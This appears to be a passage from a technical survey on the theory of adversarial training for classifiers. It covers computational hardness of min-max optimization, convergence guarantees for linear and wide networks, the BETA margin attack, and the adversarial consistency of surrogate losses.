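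The earlier proofs needed the two players' choices to stay close together. Hardness proofs for Nash equilibria achieve this by rewarding one player for imitating the other, but in a zero-sum game the other player then gains by moving away. The earlier proofs therefore used a coupled constraint to keep the choices close. Bernasconi and Castiglioni remove this constraint by building two PPAD-hard problems into one game. The first is to find consistent values in a circuit with feedback, and the second is a linear variational inequality, a type of equilibrium problem. At any stationary pair, either all the circuit's gates work and the players' choices solve the first problem, or a gate fails. A failed gate forces the players' choices together, which gives a solution to the second problem.

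Their payoff function is complicated, but Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, also prove hardness for quadratic payoffs with no squared terms, in which each variable appears in at most three terms. Anagnostides and others obtained similar results at the same time. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) concerns games with only two variables and a smaller complexity class, CLS. Searching a fine enough grid solves a two-variable problem in time polynomial in $1/\nu$, so hardness there can matter only at very high precision.

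The 2026 results remove the main reason to think the hardness theorem might not apply to adversarial training. But they are worst-case results about specially constructed payoffs, with many variables and a tolerance that shrinks as the number of variables grows, so they don't show that training any particular network is hard. They also concern pairs in which both players are stationary, whereas adversarial training needs only the defender's half of a min-max solution. A defender with a nearly perfect attack could use the descent guarantee of Jin and colleagues, but finding that attack may be just as intractable.

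### What a stationary point says about robust accuracy

Wang and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the algorithm can find a robust model if the gap is small enough. This does not follow, because a stationary point can have a high loss. For example, with ten equally common classes, a ReLU network whose weights and biases are all zero gives every class a probability of 10% for every input. All perturbations then give the same loss, so the first-order gap is zero. The parameter gradient over the whole training set is also zero, so the network is at a stationary point, yet its loss is 2.30 and its adversarial risk is 90%. This starting point is artificial, but the small networks of Mądry and colleagues ended up similarly useless after training against PGD.

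The theorem also bounds only the average over all training steps, so the final network may be farther from stationary than the average suggests. It covers only the training data, so it does not rule out robust overfitting.

A small gradient guarantees a low loss only if the defender's problem also has suitable structure. Suppose the worst-case loss can reach zero and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition in the parameters with modulus 1, so that it is at most half the squared gradient norm. In the numerical example, the floor of 2 would then guarantee only that the loss is at most 1. Since every misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, a loss of 1 is compatible with an adversarial risk of 100%. Even with unlimited training, guaranteeing a risk of at most 10% on the training data would require a gap of about 0.0007.

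## Convergence guarantees for overparameterized networks

A stationary point can have a high robust training loss, but proofs exist that adversarial training brings this loss close to zero for linear classifiers on data they can separate, and for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The proofs for these networks mostly bound the loss under the attack used in training, which equals the worst-case loss only if that attack finds the worst-case perturbations.

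### Linear classifiers on separable data

Suppose a linear classifier with weights $w$ and no intercept can classify every training example correctly. Its margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point, and $\gamma$ is the largest margin that any $w$ achieves. An attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to $\varepsilon$ lowers every example's score from $y\,w^\top x$ to $y\,w^\top x-\varepsilon\|w\|$.

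If $\varepsilon<\gamma$, some $w$ classifies every training point correctly under all allowed perturbations. Scaling up this $w$ pushes the worst-case loss toward zero, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction matters. If $\varepsilon>\gamma$, no linear classifier can do this. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) show in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that adversarial training then has a single finite solution and amounts to clean training with a penalty on the norm of the weights.

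Gradient descent on clean data also approaches the direction with the largest margin, which is the most robust to Euclidean attacks. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon<\gamma$ therefore leads to the same classifier, but can get there much faster. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one training point, $(1,0)$ with label $+1$, and initial weights $(0,c)$. Clean gradients never change the second weight, so the first weight has to outgrow it, but the first weight grows only logarithmically.

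With $c=1$, logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, clean training takes about 5 billion steps to reach a margin of 0.999 out of a possible 1. Adversarial training with $\varepsilon=0.999$ takes three steps. The term $\varepsilon\|w\|$ penalizes both weights, so it quickly shrinks the useless one.

Charles and colleagues overstate how slow clean training is. Their lower bound implies that reaching a margin of 0.9 in this example takes more than 22,000 steps, but nine are enough. The number of steps grows exponentially as the target margin $\alpha$ approaches 1, but roughly like $e^{c/\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}}$, not the $e^{c/(1-\alpha)}$ they state.

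For logistic regression with exact attacks, Charles and colleagues prove that the robust training loss falls like $(\log t)^2/t$ after $t$ gradient steps. The margin reaches $\varepsilon$ after a number of steps polynomial in the number of examples and in $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)$. On two classes of the Iris dataset, the margin rose quickly to $\varepsilon$ and then grew slowly.

Full refitting has no such guarantee, even if the learner keeps every old adversarial example. Suppose the learner can pick any classifier in each round that separates the original data and all the adversarial examples so far. It can never return to a classifier that an earlier attack fooled, so the simple cycles of alternating best responses cannot occur. But with just two training points in $d$ dimensions, it may take a number of rounds exponential in $d$ to reach a good margin, because high-dimensional space contains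 exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions and the learner can keep choosing a bad classifier in a new one. This is a worst case, since a learner that always picked the separator with the largest margin would succeed immediately.

### Where the speedup comes from

A single training point at $x=1$ illustrates the speedup. With the exponential loss $e^{-(1-\varepsilon)w}$ and very small gradient steps from $w=0$, the weight at time $t$ is

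$$w(t)=\frac{\log\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)^2t\big)}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Weight at $t=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | 46.2 |
| 0.98 | 80.5 |
| 0.999 | 10.0 |

The attack keeps the loss high, so the gradients stay large and the weight grows faster. If $\varepsilon$ is too close to the margin, however, the gradient is small from the beginning. Li and colleagues show that, with more features, the component of the weight vector orthogonal to the best direction stays bounded, under a condition on the examples closest to the boundary. The vector's direction therefore improves as its length grows.

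For a fixed $\varepsilon$, the improvement over clean training is only a constant factor, since the weight still eventually grows logarithmically. To get a faster rate, Li and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ so that $\gamma-\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the planned number of steps. Getting within distance $D$ of the best direction then takes about $1/D^2$ steps instead of $e^{1/D}$, ignoring constants and the number of examples. For $D=0.05$, that is 400 steps instead of 485 million. However, choosing $\varepsilon$ this way requires knowing $\gamma$ in advance.

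Li and colleagues also saw a speedup in networks with one hidden layer that learned to distinguish 2s from 9s in MNIST. Adversarial training lowered the loss on clean training images faster than clean training did, but the advantage shrank as the hidden layer widened.

### Other norms and deeper networks

With other norms, the attack also changes the final classifier. Training then approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin after the worst perturbation. For the points $(2,1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-2,-1)$ with label $-1$, clean training converges to the direction $(2,1)$, which resists $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size up to 1.67. Adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.5 converges to the direction $(3,1)$ and raises the limit to 1.75. With any attack size between 1 and 2, it converges to $(1,0)$, which resists perturbations of size up to 2, the largest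 size any direction can resist for these points. Li and colleagues prove convergence to the maximum-margin direction for general $\ell_q$ attacks, but only at a rate of about $1/\log t$.

Lv and Zhu (2022) extend the analysis to deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. ReLU networks without bias terms are an example. When these networks are trained against FGSM or PGD, the direction of the weights approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin on the adversarial examples. In a nonlinear network, this point may not have the largest margin. The result is stronger for deep linear networks on separable data, where the product of the weight matrices converges to the maximum-margin direction.

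### Why wide networks are almost convex

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) gave the first convergence proof for wide nonlinear networks in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) refined it in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*. Both proofs work in the lazy regime, where the weights stay so close to their random initial values that the network is almost linear in them.

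Zhang and colleagues consider a two-layer ReLU network with $m$ hidden units and inputs of length 1. They train only the weights of the hidden units and fix the output weights at $\pm m^{-1/3}$. If each unit's weight vector moves by at most $R/m^{2/3}$, the $m$ small changes can add up to a change of $R$ in the output. But each unit moves so little that only a fraction of about $R/m^{1/6}$ of them switch on or off at a given input. If no units switched, the network would be exactly linear in its weights, so the error of the linear approximation is at most of order

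$$\frac{R^2}{m^{1/6}}.$$

Halving this error takes 64 times as many units. If the hidden constant were 1, an error of 0.1 would require a million units for $R=1$ and $10^{18}$ for $R=10$.

The approximation also has to hold at every allowed input at once, because the attacker chooses the input after seeing the weights. Earlier proofs for clean training covered one fixed input at a time. Zhang and colleagues show that the probability of failure at a fixed input is exponentially small in $m^{1/3}$. So they can cover the whole input space with a very fine grid and still need a width only polynomial in the dimension $d$.

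### Low regret against any attack

The loss is convex in the network's output, and the output is almost linear in the weights. At any fixed set of perturbed inputs, the loss is therefore almost convex in the weights. Let $L_t(W)$ be the average loss of the weights $W$ on the inputs that the attack produces at step $t$. Gradient descent then behaves like a no-regret algorithm. After a number of steps proportional to $R^2/\tau^2$, for any fixed weights $W^*$ close enough to the initial ones,

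$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(W_t)\;\le\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(W^*)+\tau\;\le\;\hat\rho(W^*)+\tau,$$

where $\hat\rho$ is the robust training loss. The second inequality holds because no attack can hurt $W^*$ more than the worst one. If a robust network exists near initialization, training must therefore reach a low loss under the attack it uses.

Unlike most of the stationary-point theorems, this proof does not require the loss to be concave in the perturbation. It even allows the attack to change abruptly as the weights change. The bound applies to the average over all steps, and therefore to the best step, but not necessarily to the final network.

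### Is there a robust network nearby?

For two-layer networks with smooth activations, Gao and colleagues assume that a robust classifier exists among the functions associated with the network's neural tangent kernel, which describes the linear model that an extremely wide network behaves like. They show that a wide enough network can approximate this classifier with weights close to their initial values. The required width depends on the data, the threat set and the target loss $\tau$.

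For a network whose hidden units output the square of a ReLU, the guarantee has a more explicit width, of order $\tau^{-(d+1)}$ up to a logarithm and a data-dependent constant, where $\tau$ is the target loss and $d$ is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee would require about $10^{3073}$ units for a target loss of 0.1, ignoring the logarithm and constant.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this exponential dependence on $d$ by constructing a robust classifier directly. For training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with target values $y_i$, they use

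$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,q(x_i^\top x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial that is close to 1 if $x$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $x_i$ and close to 0 if $x$ is far from $x_i$. Near each training input, only that input's term matters, so the function returns approximately the right value whatever the attacker does. A wide ReLU network near initialization can approximate $f^*$ at every input.

The required width is polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$, where the separation is $s=r(r-2\varepsilon)$ and $r$ is the smallest distance between any two training inputs, including inputs from the same class. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the exponent $1/s$ is about 0.8 for $r=1.2$, 5 for $r=0.5$, and 50 for $r=0.2$. Zhang and colleagues examined 500 CIFAR-10 images and found that most were well separated. They suggest leaving out the rest and counting them as errors.

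Even for well-separated data, a polynomial width requirement can be impractically large. With $n=50{,}000$, $\tau=0.1$ and $s=1$, the proof uses a polynomial of degree up to about 400 and allows coefficients as large as roughly $10^{737}$. The theorem shows how the required width scales but does not explain why networks of ordinary size train successfully.

The function $f^*$ is also essentially a lookup table, with values close to 0 far from the training inputs, so the proof gives no guarantee of accuracy on new examples.

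The table compares the assumptions, with constants and logarithms omitted. $H$ is the number of hidden layers that training updates.

| Result | Model | Width | Data assumptions | Loss covered by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Linear | Not applicable | Separable with margin above $\varepsilon$ | Worst case, since the attack is exact |
| Gao and colleagues | Deep ReLU, with weights projected back near initialization | $R^9H^{16}/\tau^7$, and at least $d^2$ | Threat sets of examples with different labels do not overlap | Training attack, compared with the best nearby network |
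| Gao and colleagues | Two layers, smooth activation | $R^4/\tau^2$ | The same, plus a robust classifier in the kernel's function space | Training attack |
| Gao and colleagues | Two layers, squared ReLU | $\tau^{-(d+1)}$ | Threat sets with different labels do not overlap, even after changing the signs of inputs | Training attack |
| Zhang and colleagues | Two layers, ReLU | Polynomial in $d$ and $(n/\tau)^{1/s}$ | All training inputs more than $2\varepsilon$ apart | Training attack |

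The result for deep networks does not show that the best nearby network is robust, so the loss it guarantees could be high. Doubling the depth $H$ also multiplies the required width by 65,536. Gao and colleagues suspect that the projection is unnecessary in practice, and the two-layer theorems do not require it.

### The attack in the bound

The wide-network theorems hold for any attack that stays within the threat set, including one that leaves every input unchanged. For that attack, they guarantee only a low loss on clean training data. They also cover FGSM, so they are consistent with catastrophic overfitting.

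If the training attack is exact, the same theorems bound the worst-case loss at the best step. If the attack always comes within $\Delta$ of the highest loss, they bound the worst-case loss by $\tau+\Delta$. The defender rarely knows $\Delta$ for a neural network, so showing that a trained network resists every allowed attack requires other methods.

### Robust fitting needs more capacity

Gao and colleagues also prove that fitting data robustly can require a much larger model than fitting it without an attacker. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class of classifiers can assign every combination of labels. Some classes of networks can fit any $n$ points with a VC dimension of at most about $n\log n$, but a class that can robustly fit any $n$ well-separated points must have a VC dimension of at least order $nd$.

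The proof puts $d$ points close together and splits them into two groups by label. Each group fits inside its own ball, and the two balls are separate. A classifier that is robust on both balls therefore labels all $d$ points correctly, although it fits only two training examples. Repeating this construction with $n/2$ pairs of balls, placed far apart, gives about $nd/2$ points with arbitrary labels.

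For 50,000 examples of CIFAR-10's dimension, that is about 77 million points. This is consistent with how small networks collapsed in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, but the theorem requires robustness for every possible labeling. The labels of real images are far more regular, so fitting them robustly may require much less capacity.

### Why lazy networks can stay vulnerable

Wang, Ullah and others (2022) prove that two-layer networks in the lazy regime can learn to classify well and still be vulnerable to an attack that takes a single gradient step. The weights stay so close to their random initial values that training does not remove the network's initial sensitivity.

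A calculation shows how this can happen. Consider the network

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}a_r\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_r^\top x),\qquad a_r=\pm1,$$

with standard normal initial weights $w_r$ and an input of length 1. The size of the initial output is typically about 0.7, but the gradient with respect to the input has a length of about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39 for $d=3{,}072$. A perturbation of length 0.02 is then enough to change the output's sign.

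If training moves each $w_r$ by at most $1/\sqrt m$, the output at a given input can change by at most 1, and in a very wide network the gradient shrinks only slightly. So a perturbation of length 0.05 is still enough.

The proofs for two-layer networks avoid this problem partly through their initialization. Gao and colleagues pair identical hidden units with opposite output weights, so the initial network outputs zero for every input and gives an attacker no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues make the output weights small enough that the initial function vanishes as the network widens. In both proofs, $R$ can also grow with the difficulty of the data, and extra width keeps the network nearly linear. Lazy training can produce a robust network, but the usual initialization and a small fixed limit on movement may prevent it.

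### What happens if training continues

Fu and Wang (2024) find another problem with very wide networks by extending the neural tangent kernel to adversarial training. They derive formulas for how the linearized network changes under squared loss. If training continues long enough, the network approaches the one clean training would have produced, so it loses the robustness it gained earlier. Fu and Wang propose this as an explanation for robust overfitting. Other accounts attribute robust overfitting to an overly strong defender or to forgotten features.

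This decay does not contradict the regret bounds, which guarantee a low loss only at the best of a limited number of steps. A network can become robust and then lose that robustness with further training. The decay is also a reason to stop training early, although the analysis applies to extremely wide networks with squared loss and may not describe robust overfitting in ordinary networks.

### Adversarial error on new examples

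The guarantees above concern the training data. Li and Telgarsky (2023), by contrast, prove that adversarial training of a shallow network can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible adversarial risk on new examples. Their theorem covers general data distributions and threat sets, but it requires early stopping and an attack that always finds the worst perturbation.

The proof first shows that continuous functions can come arbitrarily close to the best adversarial risk, even though the best classifier may be discontinuous at its decision boundary. A wide network can approximate such a function without its weights moving far from initialization. Staying near initialization also limits overfitting, so a low robust loss on enough training examples carries over to new ones.

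Even the lowest possible risk may be high, as in the earlier example of two Gaussians. With an attack like PGD, the theorem's premise holds only if PGD finds the worst perturbation.

Mianjy and Arora (2023) address this premise by changing the attacker's loss. Cross-entropy is so flat when the classifier is confident that a gradient attack has little to follow. They reflect the loss about the origin, which gives

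$$-\log(1+e^z)$$

for a correct-class score $z$. At $z=20$, where cross-entropy is almost flat, the slope of this function has a size of almost 1. With the reflected loss, they prove convergence for both the PGD attack and the training of a two-layer network. The result holds for any width and initialization, so it does not depend on the lazy regime, but it assumes linearly separable data.

### Learning robust features

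In the lazy regime, hidden units barely change, so the network cannot learn new features. In 2020 work on what they call feature purification, Allen-Zhu and Li study a two-layer ReLU network whose hidden units do change. Each input combines a few features from a large collection. Clean training gives the hidden units useful features but also leaves a small mixture of many other features in their weights.

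Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on its main feature and 0.01 on each of 10,000 others. If an ordinary input contains ten of the others at strength 1, their small weights add only 0.1 to the score. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.01 can shift the score by 1.01, and 1.00 of that shift comes from the small weights. Adversarial training removes most of this mixture of small weights, and therefore most of the attacker's influence.

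Allen-Zhu and Li prove that for certain data, training against a one-step gradient attack makes the network robust to every perturbation of the same size. This result is stronger than the regret bounds, and it shows that one-step training does not always collapse. They also prove that simpler models, including linear classifiers and the neural tangent kernel of the same network, cannot be robust to perturbations of this size on the same data. Li and Telgarsky's theorem is consistent with this because a lazy network may need an enormous width to approach the best possible risk.

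Li and Li (2025) reach a related conclusion for a two-layer convolutional network and images that contain both robust features, which are hard to perturb but appear in few places, and non-robust features, which are easy to perturb but appear in many. Under clean training, the network mostly learns the non-robust features. Adversarial training provably strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones.

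Both analyses explain how adversarial training can change what a network learns, which analyses in the lazy regime cannot do. But both assume that the data has a particular structure, and real images may have features that do not fit these categories so clearly.

### Games between two neural networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove convergence to an equilibrium when both players are two-layer networks. The payoff must be strongly convex in the minimizing network's outputs and strongly concave in the maximizing network's, but it need not be convex or concave in their weights. It consists of a separate term for each player's outputs and a bilinear term that couples them.

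A loss that is convex in the outputs helps only if changing the weights can move the outputs in every direction. Suppose a player's output is $\theta^3$ and its loss is $(\theta^3-1)^2$. At $\theta=0$, the output has zero slope, so gradient descent stays there even though the loss is 1. A network avoids this problem if the smallest singular value of its Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights) stays above zero. Each player's objective then satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

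Wide networks with random weights meet this condition at the start of training with high probability. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis then bound the total distance the weights move and show that the weights never leave the region where the condition holds. If the players take turns updating, the distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

The proof needs a width of roughly $n^3/d$, while similar results for a single network need a width proportional to $n$. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, $n^3/d$ is about 41 billion hidden units per player, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes smooth activations and the existence of an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis acknowledge that under their conditions, the players start mildly close to equilibrium.

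The paper presents adversarial training as an application, but its theorem does not cover the usual form. The theorem requires a bilinear term coupling the two networks' outputs, whereas an attack network's perturbation passes through the classifier. A second theorem is closer to an adversarial attack because the players choose the inputs of two fixed networks. However, those networks have random weights instead of trained ones, and no bound $\varepsilon$ limits how far the players can change the inputs.

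## Surrogate losses and the error the players care about

The convergence guarantees so far mostly concern a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, but the attacker wants to cause errors and the defender wants to prevent them. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy suits the defender but not the attacker. Cross-entropy divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by lowering the loss. An attacker who raises the loss raises this bound but may leave the error at zero.

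### A high loss without an error

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can miss an input that the classifier gets wrong. For example, a classifier with 1,000 classes might give the correct class a probability just above 0.001 at one perturbed input, and every other class about 0.001. Its prediction is correct, with a cross-entropy of about 6.9. At another perturbed input, it might split almost all the probability between the correct class and a slightly more likely wrong class. It then predicts the wrong class, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.69, so the attacker chooses the first input.

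The problem grows with the number of classes. With $K$ classes, a correct prediction gives the correct class a probability of at least $1/K$, so its cross-entropy loss is at most $\log K$, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes and 2.3 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. With two classes the limit is $\log 2$, and every error has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so an attacker who finds the true maximum of cross-entropy also finds an error if one exists. Robey and colleagues' objection to cross-entropy attacks therefore applies only to three or more classes.

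They also give an example with a linear classifier whose scores for three classes at the input $(x_1,x_2)$ are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The input $(0,-1)$ belongs to class 1, and the attacker can move it up to 0.8 in Euclidean distance.

| Attacker maximizes | Perturbation | Scores afterwards | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | Correct | 0.97 |
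| Score of class 3 minus score of class 1 | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | Wrong | 0.92 |

The cross-entropy attack lowers the correct class's score without favoring either wrong class, so neither scores higher than the correct one. Attacks on randomized ensembles went wrong in much the same way when they used the averaged loss.

### Different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues let the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong class wins. If $s_j(x)$ is the score of class $j$, the margin of a wrong class $j$ over the correct class $y$ is

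$$m_j(\delta)=s_j(x+\delta)-s_y(x+\delta).$$

The defender still minimizes cross-entropy:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\delta^*\in\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\,\max_{j\ne y}\,m_j(\delta).$$

The two players now have different payoffs, as in Stackelberg prediction games.

Apart from ties, the classifier errs at $x+\delta$ exactly when some wrong class has a positive margin. The perturbation $\delta^*$, which attains the highest margin in the threat set, therefore causes an error if any allowed perturbation does. But for a neural network, gradient steps may not find the highest margin.

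The attack, called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the highest margin. Ten steps on CIFAR-10 therefore take 90 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for PGD. With 1,000 classes they would take 9,990. BETA-AT, the training method, updates the classifier on the perturbation that BETA keeps. Robey and colleagues also describe a smoothed version that uses the perturbations for all wrong classes and gives more weight to those with higher margins.

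"Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" claims that the usual surrogate objective voids all guarantees of robustness. This is too strong, because the upper bound on adversarial risk still holds if the attacker finds the true maximum of cross-entropy. That bound can be very loose, as in the example with 1,000 classes, and the margin attack gives a bound that is at least as tight.

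BETA-AT still treats the perturbation as a constant when it updates the parameters, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, because the attacker maximizes something other than the defender's loss.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. The table gives accuracy under three attacks, first at the checkpoint that did best on validation data and then at the end of training. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training that change the defender's loss, and APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. The number after each training method's name is how many attack steps it uses.

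| Training | 10-step PGD | 10-step BETA | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 | 46.7% → 39.9% | 43.6% → 40.2% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 | 47.9% → 42.3% | 44.3% → 41.0% | 43.3% → 41.3% |
| MART, 10 | 49.1% → 41.1% | 44.8% → 41.2% | 45.0% → 42.9% |
| BETA-AT, 10 | 45.7% → 45.4% | 44.5% → 44.4% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 | 50.0% → 48.7% | 46.9% → 45.9% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

With early stopping, 10-step BETA-AT is no more robust to APGD than PGD training, but it is more robust at the end of training. The 20-step version does better at both checkpoints, but each of its attacks takes 18 times as many gradient computations as an attack in PGD training.

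BETA is more useful for testing. On nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard, 30 steps of BETA gave accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster. However, a 30-step targeted version of APGD, one of AutoAttack's four components, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. The results support targeting each wrong class in turn, but they do not show that BETA is better than existing attacks that do this.

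### Does the mismatch cause robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to using the wrong surrogate for the attacker. In their runs, BETA-AT nearly eliminates it. The amount of overfitting measured depends on the attack, since the PGD-trained network loses 6.8 points of accuracy under 10-step PGD but 1.7 under APGD. Measured by the lowest accuracy under any reported attack at each checkpoint, the PGD-trained network loses about 4 points and the network trained with 10-step BETA-AT loses 0.2.

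This does not show that the mismatch is the cause, because BETA-AT also uses a much more thorough attack. If robust overfitting comes from an imbalance between the players, a stronger attacker would help regardless of which loss it maximized. Robey and colleagues ran PGD training with up to 20 steps, but even 5-step BETA-AT uses 45 gradient computations per attack. A fairer test would give a cross-entropy attack the same number of gradient computations, spread over several starting points.

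Two other observations count against their explanation. The margin attack, BETA, finds no more errors on the overfitted network than the cross-entropy attack does, though it should if the mismatch were making cross-entropy attacks miss errors. On test images at the end of PGD training, accuracy is 39.9% under 10-step PGD and 40.2% under BETA. The mismatch is also possible from the first epoch, whereas the decline began after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100.

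Two-class problems would directly test whether the mismatch is the only cause of robust overfitting. The exact cross-entropy and margin attacks are equivalent when there are two classes, so if the mismatch were the only cause, accurate attacks should prevent robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues tested only CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### Adversarial consistency

With two classes, cross-entropy gives the attacker the right target, but it can still fail the defender. A surrogate loss is adversarially consistent if driving the worst-case surrogate loss to its minimum always drives the adversarial risk to its minimum too. Formally, let $\phi$ be a loss that depends on the score $f(x)$ times the label, $R_\phi^\varepsilon(f)$ its expected worst-case value, and $R^\varepsilon(f)$ the adversarial risk. For every data distribution and every sequence of classifiers $f_n$, consistency requires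 that

$$R_\phi^\varepsilon(f_n)\to\inf_f R_\phi^\varepsilon(f)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad R^\varepsilon(f_n)\to\inf_f R^\varepsilon(f).$$

The definition assumes exact attacks and usually lets the defender choose any measurable function. Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative derivative at zero. Logistic loss (two-class cross-entropy) and hinge loss both meet this condition.

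The first negative results concerned calibration, a version of the same property for one input at a time. In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under Euclidean attacks. In one of their simulations, training with a shifted hinge loss left 10.4% of points close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable, compared with 1.2% for a calibrated nonconvex loss, although the hinge classifier made fewer errors on clean data.

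Bao and colleagues later rewrote the paper because it had used the wrong definition of calibration. They kept the main results but withdrew a claim that calibration always implies consistency, because Awasthi and others had found a counterexample. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) concludes that many losses used in practice are not guaranteed to have either property. It proves positive results for some losses under assumptions that include realizability, meaning that some classifier has zero error.

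Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, extended the negative result for linear classifiers by showing that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent over all measurable functions. They also criticized the earlier papers for counting a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker. If a single input has either label with equal probability, a score of zero minimizes the surrogate but always counts as an error, although always predicting $+1$ would be wrong only half the time.

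### Why an even chance of either label causes trouble

If both labels are equally likely at an input, a score of $\alpha$ has an expected loss of

$$\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha).$$

For a convex loss, this expected loss is never less than $\phi(0)$, so a score of zero is optimal. Scores near zero, of either sign, give almost the same expected loss. Without an attacker the sign doesn't matter, since either prediction is wrong half the time. But if the sign varies within the threat set, an attacker can move each example to a point where the prediction is wrong.

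Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, illustrate this with two equally common classes that have the same uniform distribution on a ball. The attacker can move any point in the ball to any other. The table shows the result for logistic loss, whose lowest possible value here is 0.6931.

| Score | Worst-case loss | Adversarial risk |
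|---|---|---|
| −0.01 everywhere | 0.6932 | 1/2 |
| −0.01 everywhere except 0.01 at the center | 0.6982 | 1 |
| −0.0001 everywhere except 0.0001 at the center | 0.6932 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the attacker moves points of class $-1$ to the center and points of class $+1$ away from it. As the scores shrink toward zero, the loss approaches its minimum but the classifier is wrong every time.

Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this is the only obstacle. For any continuous, nonnegative loss that never increases with the score and approaches zero for large scores, adversarial consistency holds if and only if

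$$\inf_\alpha\Big[\tfrac12\phi(\alpha)+\tfrac12\phi(-\alpha)\Big]<\phi(0).$$

No convex loss satisfies this. The ordinary sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ also fails, because the left side equals $\phi(0) = 1/2$ for every $\alpha$. Shifting the loss to $1/(1+e^{\alpha-1})$ raises $\phi(0)$ to 0.73 while the left side stays at $1/2$, so the shifted loss is consistent. Meunier and colleagues had conjectured that a family of shifted losses is consistent.

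The margin loss $\min(1,\max(1-\alpha/\rho,0))$, with $\rho>0$, is also consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed show that its distance from the minimum bounds the excess adversarial risk up to a constant factor. However, it is harder to optimize because it is flat for all negative scores, so the defender gets no gradient from an example that the attacker has pushed well past the boundary.

### When the optimal robust classifier is unique

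A loss that fails for one distribution may work for others. Frank's *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* determines for which distributions convex losses that are consistent without an attacker also work with one. If the distribution has a density, such a loss works exactly when the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy, though several different classifiers may be optimal.

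Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the regions where two optimal classifiers predict $+1$. The classifiers are equivalent if every region that contains $A_1 \cap A_2$ and lies within $A_1 \cup A_2$ is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent. The defender can then change predictions where two optimal classifiers disagree without raising the adversarial risk. If uniqueness fails, some region between the intersection and union of two optimal regions has higher adversarial risk, and scores close to zero can produce that region with almost no increase in surrogate loss.

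In the earlier example of two Gaussians with means $-1$ and $1$ and variance 1, the optimal robust classifier is unique if $\varepsilon<1$, so logistic loss works at $\varepsilon=0.5$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the attacker can make the two classes coincide, so always predicting $+1$ and always predicting $-1$ are both optimal, with a risk of $1/2$. A classifier that predicts $+1$ only at $x=1$ lies between these two but has a risk of about 0.58, because the attacker can also move nearby points of class $-1$ to $x=1$. Shrinking this classifier's scores toward zero without changing their signs brings the logistic loss arbitrarily close to its minimum but leaves the risk unchanged.

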